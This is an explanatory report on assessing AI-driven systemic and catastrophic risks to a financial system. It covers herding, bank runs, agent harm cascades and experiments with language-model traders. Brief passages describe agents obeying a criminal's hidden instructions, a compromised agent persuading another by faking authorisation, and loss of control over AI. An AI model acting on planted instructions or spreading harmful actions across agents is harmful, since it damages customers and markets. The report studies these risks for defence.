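# How a country can assess catastrophic and systemic AI risks to its financial system and economy

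## Systemic risk, catastrophic risk and the routes from AI into an economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage a country's economy in several ways. Criminals can use it to attack banks, and many firms can make the same mistake because they rely on the same model. Investors can lose the money they put into AI companies, and workers can lose jobs faster than they find new ones. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators have to judge how likely such events are, how far the damage would spread and whether the country could absorb it. They draw on the long study of financial crises and on newer research into the disasters that very capable AI systems might cause.

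Market concern about AI rose quickly in 2026. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly surveys market contacts about the risks that worry them. In the autumn round, 87% named AI, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), up from 50% in the spring. The panel is small, with 20 contacts in the spring round according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026). The survey also measures concern, which may overstate or understate the danger.

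### Systemic and catastrophic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that financial services break down because part or all of the financial system is impaired, which could seriously harm the "real economy" of production and jobs. This is the standard definition, given in *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the international association of deposit insurers (IADI). It comes from a report to the G20 governments by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, as Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* recorded. EU law uses a similar definition but also counts harm to the EU's internal market, according to *Main concepts*, a page by Luxembourg's central bank (BCL). A bank can fail without disrupting the wider system if its customers move elsewhere and payments continue.

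Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event so severe that a country's normal institutions and reserves could not absorb it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a global threshold, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Catastrophic and systemic risk overlap only in part. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was systemic but not catastrophic, because governments and central banks contained it with enormous loans and guarantees. An engineered pandemic could be catastrophic, but it would start outside finance and might reach the banks weeks later.

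Financial authorities also distinguish a shock, the event that starts the trouble, from a vulnerability, the existing weakness that makes it spread. If a cyber-attack hits a cloud company that forty banks depend on, the attack is the shock and the banks' dependence is the vulnerability. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concentrates on vulnerabilities because shocks are hard to predict, while weaknesses build up and recede in ways officials can monitor. The distinction is useful for AI because a supervisor can find out today how many banks would stop working if one supplier did, even though nobody can predict when the first serious AI-enabled attack on a payment system will happen.

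### What the financial system does, and what stands behind it

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years to home buyers and businesses. Markets let companies and governments borrow directly from investors by selling bonds, or raise money by selling shares. Payment systems move money between accounts, so that employers can pay wages and shops can restock. Jacklin, in *BWC Backgrounder*, sums these up as two functions, financing the economy and settling payments.

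People who own no shares still depend on credit and payments. A sound company may have to dismiss staff if it cannot renew its loan, and a sound shop has to close if it cannot take payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) recounts that panic during the 2007–2009 crisis made market participants unwilling to carry out even routine transactions.

The state therefore keeps backstops. Deposit insurance covers savers' money up to a limit, which removes most of the reason to join a bank run. The central bank lends to institutions that are solvent but short of cash, and in an emergency it can buy assets that nobody else will buy. The government backs both with its ability to borrow, which also lets it pay for rescues and unemployment benefits when tax revenue falls. But these protections encourage risk-taking. Bank owners keep the profits from risky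 lending while limited liability caps their losses, and insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does. Banks therefore take more risk than is good for society, even without AI.

### Five sources of systemic risk

That account of incentives comes from Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that oversees the stability of the whole financial system. They trace systemic risk to five sources and ask which features of AI make each one worse.

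Liquidity mismatch arises when an institution owes money that it must repay on demand but owns assets that it cannot sell quickly. Every bank is in this position. The mismatch does no harm while depositors treat their accounts as safe and don't think about the bank's health. Once news makes them think about it, each has reason to withdraw early, and even a healthy bank cannot repay everyone on the same day.

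Institutions have a common exposure when the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults, could harm many of them. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to a biological system without diversity, which one change in climate can destroy. Institutions can share an exposure even if they have no contracts with each other, because a fire sale by one lowers the price of assets the others own.

Interconnectedness means that debts and contracts link institutions to one another. In a chain, one default passes losses from each institution to the next. In a hub-and-spoke network, trouble at the hub reaches every institution connected to it at once. Lack of substitutes means that a vital service has very few suppliers. Card payments depend heavily on Visa and Mastercard, and some derivatives markets depend on a single clearing house.

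Leverage, the use of borrowed money, magnifies losses and can force investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds. A 5% fall in price costs it $5 million, half of its own money. If its lenders limit its holdings to ten times its own money, it can now hold only $50 million of bonds, so it has to sell $45 million worth while prices are falling. In a boom, rising prices let investors borrow and buy more.

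The committee's report lists eleven existing features of AI that can worsen these sources. The table keeps its order.

| Feature of AI | How it can worsen systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Users and supervisors cannot see clearly what a system does, so hidden exposures and irreplaceable suppliers come to light only in a crisis |
| Concentration and entry barriers | A few AI providers become hubs for the whole system, and changing provider is slow and expensive |
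| Model uniformity | Firms with the same models take similar positions and react alike to news |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Good results in calm times encourage risk, and one visible error can end the trust abruptly |
| Speed | Faster reactions amplify booms and busts and leave less time to stop a process that has gone wrong |
| Opacity and concealment | People can hide positions, and their trading partners rush to get out when the truth emerges, as with the insurer AIG in 2008 |
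| Malicious uses | Fraudsters, hackers and market manipulators reach more victims |
| Hallucinations and misinformation | Many investors act on the same false output and sell together on discovering it |
| Dependence on past data | Models underrate events that are rare or have never happened |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling could put a widely used provider out of action |
| Inscrutability | Surprising behaviour or a newly found flaw triggers a run on positions that rest on the model |

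The authors add two possible future features, loss of human control over AI and complete human reliance on it.

The ranking reflects how many of the five sources each feature touches, according to the body of the report, although the executive summary describes it as "in order of importance". That summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM and was then extensively edited. Monitoring challenges touch all five sources, concentration and model uniformity four each, and legal status and inscrutability one each. The report states that the count does not measure intensity, and that a feature touching two sources could be more dangerous than one touching four. Malicious use ranks seventh, for example, but this is not evidence that cyber-attacks matter less than speed. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version, singles out the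 first five rows. The ranking is based on expert reasoning rather than measurements, so it works better as a checklist than as a guide to where a country should spend its money.

### Five routes from AI to economic harm

The first route is AI used inside finance. Banks, traders and insurers adopt AI for their own purposes, and the harm comes from how their systems behave together. The Financial Stability Board (2024) identified four weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyber risk, and poor models or data. AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, have since increased the risk. In November 2026 the Bank of England examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, and warned of larger market swings and pressure on cash (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the same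 month Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described a more ordinary problem, as Reuters reported. A bank may be unable to tell whether an agent trying to act in a customer's account has the customer's permission.

People can also use AI to attack the financial system, through hacking, fraud or false rumours that start a run. The target need not be a bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, shocks from cyber events can spread through the links between financial institutions, market infrastructure and service providers, and existing weaknesses can then amplify them. The Federal Reserve's survey contacts mention cyber-attacks less often than AI as a whole, but in the autumn of 2026 they rated cyber-attacks and doubts about public debt as likely to have the most serious consequences, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026),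 a Chinese account of the survey.

The third route is through investment. The financial system has funded the AI boom, and the returns may disappoint even if no AI system malfunctions. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the few very large companies that own most cloud data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Those bonds are held in pension funds, insurance companies and other portfolios whose owners may never have chosen to invest in AI.

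The fourth route runs through the workers, firms and governments that banks lend to. A worker whose occupation disappears may stop paying the mortgage. A firm may default if AI can supply its product for almost nothing. A government that relies on income tax would collect less just as more people claimed benefits, which would make it less able to support banks when they most needed it. Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet materially affected the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). If AI capabilities keep advancing at their recent pace, the lack of an effect so far is weak evidence about the next few years.

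Finally, a wider AI disaster could disable what finance depends on, such as electricity, telecoms or a functioning state. Cecchetti and colleagues note that a failure in an AI system governing a power grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and quickly become a financial crisis. Chin examines six catastrophic AI risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He traces each from hazard to event to consequence. For example, the hazard could be a model able to help design a pathogen, the event the pathogen's release, and the consequence mass injury and death. He also warns that analysts neglect second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. These effects may account for most of the damage to an economy, and central bank lending cannot restore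 a power supply or replace sick workers.

### One route, step by step

Disappointing results in one industry can cause losses for a whole country through the investment route. Suppose the hyperscalers announce that their revenue from AI customers is far below their forecasts.

Shares in AI companies fall first, and households with savings in the stock market feel poorer. Data-centre operators that borrowed against future rents then struggle to renew their loans, and the bond funds, insurers and private credit funds that lent to them take losses. Investors with borrowed money have to sell other assets, which lowers prices in markets with no connection to AI. Lenders do not know who holds the losses, so they raise interest rates or stop lending, and a furniture maker cannot renew its overdraft. Firms cancel projects and dismiss staff, who then spend less.

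National output starts to fall before the banks are in trouble, because output includes investment. If companies cancel $100 billion of data centres and $60 billion of that would have gone on imported chips, domestic output falls directly by $40 billion. The credit squeeze and the fall in household spending reduce output further. A country that builds few data centres may avoid the direct loss but still suffer the credit squeeze through the bonds its pension funds own.

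The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report describes the core of this chain, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) article *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. Unexpectedly weak profits could lead to falling markets, tighter credit and less investment, which could drag down the economy, and high borrowing by hedge funds could make the fall worse. The chain can also break early, because hyperscalers guarantee much of the borrowing by smaller data-centre operators. The article notes that in a downturn they might absorb the losses and spare the rest of the system, but the guarantees may expose them to far larger losses than their balance sheets show. Whether the losses stop with the hyperscalers depends on the size of the guarantees and the hyperscalers' financial strength, and an assessor can investigate both in advance.

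### The other meaning of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" has a different meaning in AI regulation than in financial regulation. In the EU's AI Act, it means a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that others build on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A code of practice from July 2025, which helps companies comply with the Act, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Financial officials would call most of these catastrophic risks.

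Hacker, Edwards and colleagues (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this test ties systemic risk to single models, whereas decades of research on finance have found that it arises from interactions between the parts of a system. They warn that regulators may overlook small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and may apply the systemic-risk label to large models that hardly anyone depends on. An older model can also drop out of the "most advanced" group when a stronger one appears, even though the same firms still use it for the same tasks.

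For example, if twenty banks approve loans with the same small credit-scoring model and it misjudges one kind of borrower, all twenty will make the same bad loans. A financial supervisor would recognise this at once as a common exposure. But the model would fall far below the AI Act's threshold for a "model with systemic risk", so if an official asked only whether the banks used such a model, they could truthfully answer no and the official would not learn of the exposure.

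Hacker and colleagues themselves make some of the arguments for the Act's approach. A threshold spares small companies, gives developers a clear rule and directs enforcement at the most likely sources of trouble. Hacker and colleagues want the law to separate the choice of whom to regulate from the definition of the risk. For some dangers, the capability of a single model matters most. A model that lets a small group break into a clearing house could cause a crisis even if no bank had ever used it, and a supervisor who studied only the links between banks would not anticipate it.

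## What theory predicts when many firms rely on the same AI

For the financial system as a whole, it matters more whether different firms' models are wrong at the same time than how often each model is wrong, which is what banks usually test. Suppose each of 100 funds uses a model that misreads the news on one day in every 100. If the errors are independent, ten or more funds will err on the same day less than once in ten million days. If the funds all share one model, each will err just as often, but all 100 will err on the same day, about once every 100 days, and any selling this prompts will happen at once.

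### Correlation and the size of a sell-off

A standard formula covers the cases in between. Let N funds each sell an amount that varies from day to day, with a typical swing (standard deviation) of s. Let r be the correlation between any two funds' sales, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of average sales per fund, which is the square of the typical swing, is then:

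s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

As the number of funds grows, the second term shrinks because independent moves offset one another, but the first term does not. The variance of 100 funds' total sales contains 100 terms for the funds' individual variances and 9,900 for the covariances between them, so even a weak correlation accounts for most of the total when there are many funds.

Suppose 100 funds each have a typical swing of $10 million. If r is 0, the variance of the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the typical swing is $1 million per fund, or $100 million for the whole group. If r is 0.3, the variance is 100 × 0.307 = 30.7, so the typical swing is about $5.5 million per fund, or $554 million for the group. Adding more funds at that correlation hardly helps, since the swing per fund can't fall below $5.48 million. If better models halved each fund's own swing but r stayed at 0.3, the average would still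 vary by about $2.8 million, nearly three times as much as with the cruder but independent models.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve researchers (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), shows the same effect in a simulation. It calculates the buffer each AI agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needed $153, because some agents' good luck offset others' bad luck. When the 256 agents shared a base model, each needed $782. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so the fivefold gap shows how the mechanism works and is not a forecast of its size.

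The formula leaves out most of what makes a sell-off dangerous. It assumes that sales do not affect prices and that falling prices do not cause more sales. It also ignores buyers, although $554 million of sales may do little harm if other investors are keen to buy. It treats r as fixed, though r may rise under stress, and it describes typical days rather than the extreme ones that cause crises. Funds already read the same news and follow the same regulations, so r is above zero today, and the effect of AI depends on how far it would raise r above its present level.

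### Will AI make firms trade alike?

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects a large effect. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from August, Danielsson (2026) argues that most institutions will probably run the same few frontier models and buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P. Using models that firms can download and run themselves would only partly reduce this overlap, because developers train them on much the same data. If the institutions all sold at once, there would be no buyers, and the price would fall further than the news justified. He compares this with August 2007, when funds that followed the same trading strategies all sold their positions at once.

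Stefan Kerbl of Austria's central bank doubts that AI will make herding much worse. His paper *Good AI, bad for banks?* reviews reports by five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, and finds that all five list herding as a risk. He points out that trading algorithms and shared risk systems, such as BlackRock's Aladdin, have been common for decades. Investors also start from different portfolios and have different appetites for risk, so the same tool should give them different advice, and more advanced models should take more account of those differences. Prices also limit herding, because the first sale lowers the price and makes an identical second sale less attractive. Kerbl regards herding as largely social and psychological, so a change of software may not affect it much.

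Different portfolios should lower r, but the problem would remain unless r fell almost to zero. In the example above, an r of 0.1 still produces a typical swing of $3.3 million per fund, more than three times the independent figure. Differences in risk appetite also offer little protection against an error in the shared model. If the model wrongly rates a bond as likely to default, a cautious pension fund and an aggressive hedge fund will both sell it, though in different amounts.

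Kerbl's point about prices is stronger because it describes how markets work on most days, but it depends on sellers being free to wait. A fund that thinks a price is too low can keep its bonds, unless its lender demands repayment that day.

### Runs and fire sales

A bank run shows how people with good information can still bring down a sound institution. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It has $20,000 in cash and loans that will bring in $90,000 if it waits for borrowers to repay, so it can cover the $100,000 it owes with $10,000 to spare. But if it has to sell loans today, buyers will pay only $5 for every $9 of future repayments.

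If 20 depositors leave, the bank pays them in cash. If 32 leave, it must sell loans to raise another $12,000, which costs it $21,600 in future repayments. It still expects $68,400 from its remaining loans, just enough to pay the 68 depositors who stayed. If a 33rd leaves, the bank can no longer pay everyone who stayed in full. If everyone leaves, it can raise only $70,000, so the first 70 people in the queue get their money and the last 30 get nothing.

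Each depositor's best move therefore depends on what the others do. Someone who expects few withdrawals should stay and collect interest, while someone who expects 33 or more should get to the front of the queue. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Even a depositor with complete knowledge of the bank's accounts cannot work out the best move from them, because they do not show what other depositors will do.

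A fire sale elsewhere can make the bank more fragile. Suppose other banks are selling similar loans, and the price drops from $5 to $3 for every $9 of repayments. Now 26 withdrawals are enough to leave the bank short, even though its borrowers are as reliable as before. Kerbl's argument about prices fails here. A lower price normally attracts buyers and discourages sellers, but in this case it gives more depositors a reason to leave, which forces the bank to sell more loans. The same can happen to a heavily indebted fund, or to one whose investors can withdraw on demand.

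If AI agents managed the depositors' cash, then after a small shock they could check the bank's position within seconds, conclude that few others had reason to leave, and stay. Some might buy the bank's loans at a discount, which would raise the price and make the bank safer. Calm would return sooner than among people who had to wait for news. After a larger shock, the same agents might conclude that at least 33 depositors would leave and try to withdraw before them. According to Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025), the rule for every institution at the start of a crisis is to predict what the majority will do and do it first. Withdrawing is the right choice only if a crisis follows. Faster analysis brings either calm or a run sooner, and which one occurs depends on the size of the shock and on what the agents expect of one another.

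Agents can coordinate in this way without exchanging messages. When one withdraws, prices and flows change, and the others treat the change as information. If the agents keep learning from market data, each also learns from the others' actions. Danielsson thinks they could settle on either calm or crisis, but that reliance on the same few models makes crisis more likely. A shared model could equally help agents predict that everyone will stay, so his conclusion requires a further assumption about how the model responds to signs of trouble. He raises the possibility that AI lowers the threshold for acting on early, unreliable signals, so that many institutions withdraw together on a false alarm.

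### Faster crises and how authorities could respond

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada developed the wider argument in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. They found that AI amplifies three old weaknesses, which are heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and hidden positions. This happens because AI systems process information well, learn from shared data, act quickly and give each institution more reason to do what others are doing. As a result, crises become faster and more severe.

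They argue that a financial institution pursues profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000. On the remaining day it cares mainly about survival. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so an institution with a faster system will use it. *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU summary of their argument, suggests that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold could take minutes or hours. This is a judgement, because there has been no crisis driven by AI agents to measure. The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank showed that depositors can already move quickly without AI agents.

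Models are also likely to be least reliable on that one day, because crises come only about once every 43 years, by Danielsson's figure, and each differs in its details. But in a later policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) wrote that AI does not appear to pose a fundamental threat to financial stability by itself and instead works through existing vulnerabilities. If they are right, a country whose banks hold more cash and whose funds borrow less could be much safer than another country with identical AI systems.

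The pair have five proposals for authorities, which VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* lists:

- build their own AI expertise and systems;
- put AI at the centre of the divisions responsible for financial stability;
- acquire systems that can communicate directly with those of private institutions;
- set up lending facilities that start automatically;
- outsource critical AI functions to specialist vendors.

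The automatic facilities would be the biggest change. Central banks generally prefer to keep their plans vague so that banks don't take risks expecting a rescue. But officials who need a weekend to agree on a response cannot stop a run that takes an hour. If the central bank commits in advance to step in once a price has fallen 10%, trading systems have no reason to settle on a strategy that pays off only after a 15% fall. The commitment might prevent the run without the central bank spending anything. But a fund that knows its losses will stop at 10% can borrow more, and one that wants to sell to the central bank may try to push the price down to the trigger. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed facility would encourage such gaming, and the argument does not determine where the trigger should be.

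With direct links to many firms' AI systems, a supervisor could test them all with the same hypothetical shock and see whether they would all sell. Danielsson also wants authorities to record which models each firm uses and what it uses them for, major updates and incidents, and signs that firms are moving cash or cutting risk in similar ways.

Outsourcing conflicts with the rest of the programme. Authorities that rent the same frontier models as the firms they supervise will tend to miss the same dangers, as Danielsson himself warns, and may then treat their agreement with the firms as confirmation. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result with the correlation formula. If the errors of AI monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors leaves 37% of the variance of one monitor's error, and averaging 100 still leaves 31%. A second opinion from a different kind of model, or from a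 person, can therefore be more useful than dozens of copies of the same model.

### When AI agents set one another off

The theory so far concerns decisions to buy, sell or withdraw. AI agents can also do damage by sending a wrong payment, leaking data or obeying a criminal's hidden instructions. Nagaraj and Lee's monograph, dated August 2026, starts with one agent and adapts the formula that banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. Their version is:

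Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of at least one harmful action rises with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks it. If each step carries a risk h, the probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody detects and repairs. Reach, or "blast radius", is the number of accounts or systems the action can affect.

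In their simulation, a session has 12 steps, each with a 0.4% chance of a financially harmful action, so the chance of at least one in a session is 4.7%. If such an action costs ten accounts $1,000 each and staff recover 85% of the money, expected harm is 0.047 × $150 × 10, or about $70 per session. An attack in the simulation increases the risk per step to 18%, cuts recovery to 25% and multiplies the number of accounts affected by 2.5, raising expected harm to about $17,000 per session.

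The three factors get worse together, so an analyst who averages each one separately and multiplies the averages can easily underestimate the harm. If attackers target 3% of sessions in this example, that method gives an average harm of $128, while the true average is about $579. In the monograph's own simulation, the true figure was 2.1 times the one this method gave, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

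Nagaraj and Lee move from one agent to many by modeling cascades in which each harmful event raises the chance of others, as when a trick that works on one agent spreads through a shared tool. The key number is n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Suppose ten harmful events a month start independently. If n is 0.5, those ten trigger an average of five more, which trigger 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of 20. For any n below 1, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − n), so it is 100 a month when n is 0.9 and 200 when n is 0.95. Once n reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade grows until something outside the model stops it, such as staff shutting the agents down.

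A small change near the threshold can therefore double the damage, and nobody yet knows how close real systems are to it. Estimates also become unreliable there. The paper's accuracy check excludes the 0.95 case because the simulated results varied so much.

Separating agents into groups that cannot affect each other lowers the average number of further events that each event triggers. If that number is 1.5 across one large network, dividing the network into two equal, isolated groups halves it to 0.75, and ten independent events a month lead to a total of 40 instead of an endless cascade. Separation protects less well against an attacker who can trigger events in several groups at once. It also has to cover conversation between agents, not just software links, because a compromised agent can persuade another to act by making a request look authorised. If each event triggers an average of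 0.7 more through technical links and 0.5 more through persuasion, neither route would sustain a cascade alone, but the combined average of 1.2 would.

The monograph concludes that monitoring cannot remove the risk of shared and irreversible harm, so authorities should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. The assumption fits a trade that executes in milliseconds, but it fits a large payment less well if a bank can hold it for an hour while someone phones the customer. The monograph also recommends checks before settlement as a form of prevention.

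Nagaraj and Lee also find that using different models may not be enough. Suppose every firm has its own model, but each agent partly copies the average behaviour of the others. If agents pass on 20% of that average in calm conditions, copying multiplies the harm by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. If they pass on 60% under stress, the multiplier is 2.5, so harm across the whole group doubles even though the firms share no model. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. Early laboratory experiments suggest that a model's instructions affect how readily it follows others, but none that they know of has tested the effect of stress.

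### What would settle the disagreement

Kerbl and Danielsson could both be right, but at different times. Price changes may discourage firms from copying each other's trades for years, then force them to sell in a single bad week. Evidence that firms with the same AI trade differently in a calm market would support Kerbl's account of ordinary conditions, but it would be of little use in predicting how they would trade in a crisis. Kerbl and Danielsson differ on four assumptions.

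| Assumption in dispute | Finding that would support Kerbl | Finding that would support Danielsson | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a shared model on trades | Firms' trades differ once the model takes account of their portfolios | Their trades remain similar | Trading records matched to a register of the models each firm uses |
| Freedom to wait | Sellers have little debt, and other investors have cash to buy | Lenders or withdrawals force many firms to sell | Borrowing, loan terms, withdrawal rights and buyers' cash |
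| Copying under stress | Agents copy one another no more than in calm conditions | Agents copy one another more | Experiments that vary stress and instructions separately |
| Speed of the response | Buyers and central banks act as quickly as sellers | Sales or withdrawals finish first | Time-stamped orders and withdrawals, and trials of emergency lending |

Market prices alone cannot show why many funds sold at once. If 50 funds sell on the same morning, they may share a faulty model, they may be reacting to each other, or one fund's losses may have spread to the rest. Nagaraj and Lee note that all three can leave the same pattern in aggregate data, so more of that data would not help. To identify the cause, an investigator needs a change that affects some firms and not others.

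Software updates could provide such a change. When an AI company replaces a model on a known date, a supervisor could compare firms that use it with similar firms that do not. If the trades of the firms using it become more alike after the update and the other firms' trades do not, the model is probably responsible. Repeating the comparison on days when prices fall sharply would show whether the effect grows under stress. The supervisor would first need to know which firms use the model for trading or managing cash, and when each switched to the new version.

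## Experiments with AI traders and simulated depositors

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, and none that records coordination between firms. The evidence on whether AI agents herd comes from simulated markets, where researchers can give every trader the same news, change one instruction and rerun the trading day.

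The experiments use two kinds of AI. A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of markets and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on a large amount of text and receives its task as written instructions.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In 2009 two economists ran a trading game with 32 finance professionals. Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated it with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The asset in the game is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader privately sees either a white signal, which points to 100, or a blue one, which points to 0. Either colour is right 70% of the time. Traders also see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the private signal and following the majority.

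Hansen and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged their answers. In the first version of the game, the best policy is always to buy on white and sell on blue. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded, while the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second.

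The models varied widely around these averages. In the first version, Meta's Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro did so 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals.

The models' independence was partly a mistake in the second version, where the asset's value changes in only 15% of games. Traders who receive a signal know that the value has changed, but the market maker who sets the price does not, so the price responds too slowly to their orders. In one session, the price had reached only 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a blue signal would make the asset worth 30, and chose to sell if it received one. It ignored the other traders' purchases, which implied a value of 83 even for someone with a blue signal, so the profitable choice was to buy, as most of them had.

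Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decision. Herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 in the game's currency. Hansen and Lee treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do themselves. If firms do tune their models this way, the guided models resemble real trading systems more closely than the unguided ones do. Their herding can help by moving the price towards the asset's true value when the crowd is right, but it can also speed up price swings that later reverse.

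A trivial change in colour coding also had a large effect on the models' decisions. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green stood for good news and red for bad. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good.

### When every trader reads the same news

Each trader in that game receives a separate signal, so models that follow their own signals often trade differently. Hansen and Lee's definition of herding leaves out traders who act alike because they read the same news or use similar models.

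Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of similarity in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Pairs from the same developer were not significantly more alike than other pairs, so buying from several suppliers may not make a country's trading systems much more diverse. Because the remainders are correlated, averaging across ever more models could remove only about half the variance of a single model's remainder. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and one unusual model would affect six pairs, so the trend with capability is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

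Forecasting research has found similar results. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), ten language models tuned to human preferences provided about as much information in a prediction market as 1.4 independent forecasters. If the models' errors were equally large, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.68 between those errors.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market over 100 rounds, in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model and the rest traded at random. For all three models they tried, the larger the model's share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The copies received a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, so acting alike helped keep the price accurate.

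The researchers then gave every trader eight false comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. This time, prices became less accurate as the models' share of the market grew. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

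This was a harsh test because the comments told traders to use the lower estimate and no trader had another source of news. The results therefore partly reflect how readily the traders followed instructions. The researchers did not try the same comments on people, who might also have believed them, and each condition had only three runs. The experiment shows that a shared false source can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it does not measure how often a real market would face such a source.

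### Bubbles in mixed markets

Early experiments suggested that language models would calm markets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, ran some markets with copies of a single model and others with a mix of models. Each single-model market had 20 copies, according to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). The models tended to price assets close to their underlying value.

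Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, obtained more varied results with 15 models, including newer ones. They rebuilt a laboratory market in which six participants forecast a price over 50 periods and earn more when their errors are small. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's underlying value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so an inflated forecast almost comes true. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six such markets.

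In markets with six copies of the same model, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models kept the price at or very near 60. Seven other models avoided bubbles but made mostly biased forecasts. The remaining five produced bubbles, and four of those models did so in every run. Reasoning ability did not always make models safer. Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, produced bubbles with step-by-step reasoning switched on and none with it switched off.

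Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the models produced bubbles when tested alone, but bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs of the mixed market, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Testing each model separately would not have shown that this would happen.

Stable models can behave differently when they trade with other models. When Gemini-3-Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it stopped forecasting a price of 60 and instead anticipated the others' forecasts and followed the trend. It earned 536 points a period, compared with 388 for each Qwen trader, and bubbles burst faster than in a market of six Qwens. When GPT-5 Mini took Gemini's place, it also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points a period and slowed the bubbles' growth.

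These findings complicate the advice to use different models. A mix makes it less likely that all traders make the same error, but it also brings in trend-followers, and a more capable model may profit more from joining the bubble they create than from trading against it. The evidence for mixed markets is limited because Saxena and colleagues tested only one combination of six different models. Some of the larger models also recognised the original 2008 experiment, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula without having been given it.

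### Algorithms that learn not to compete

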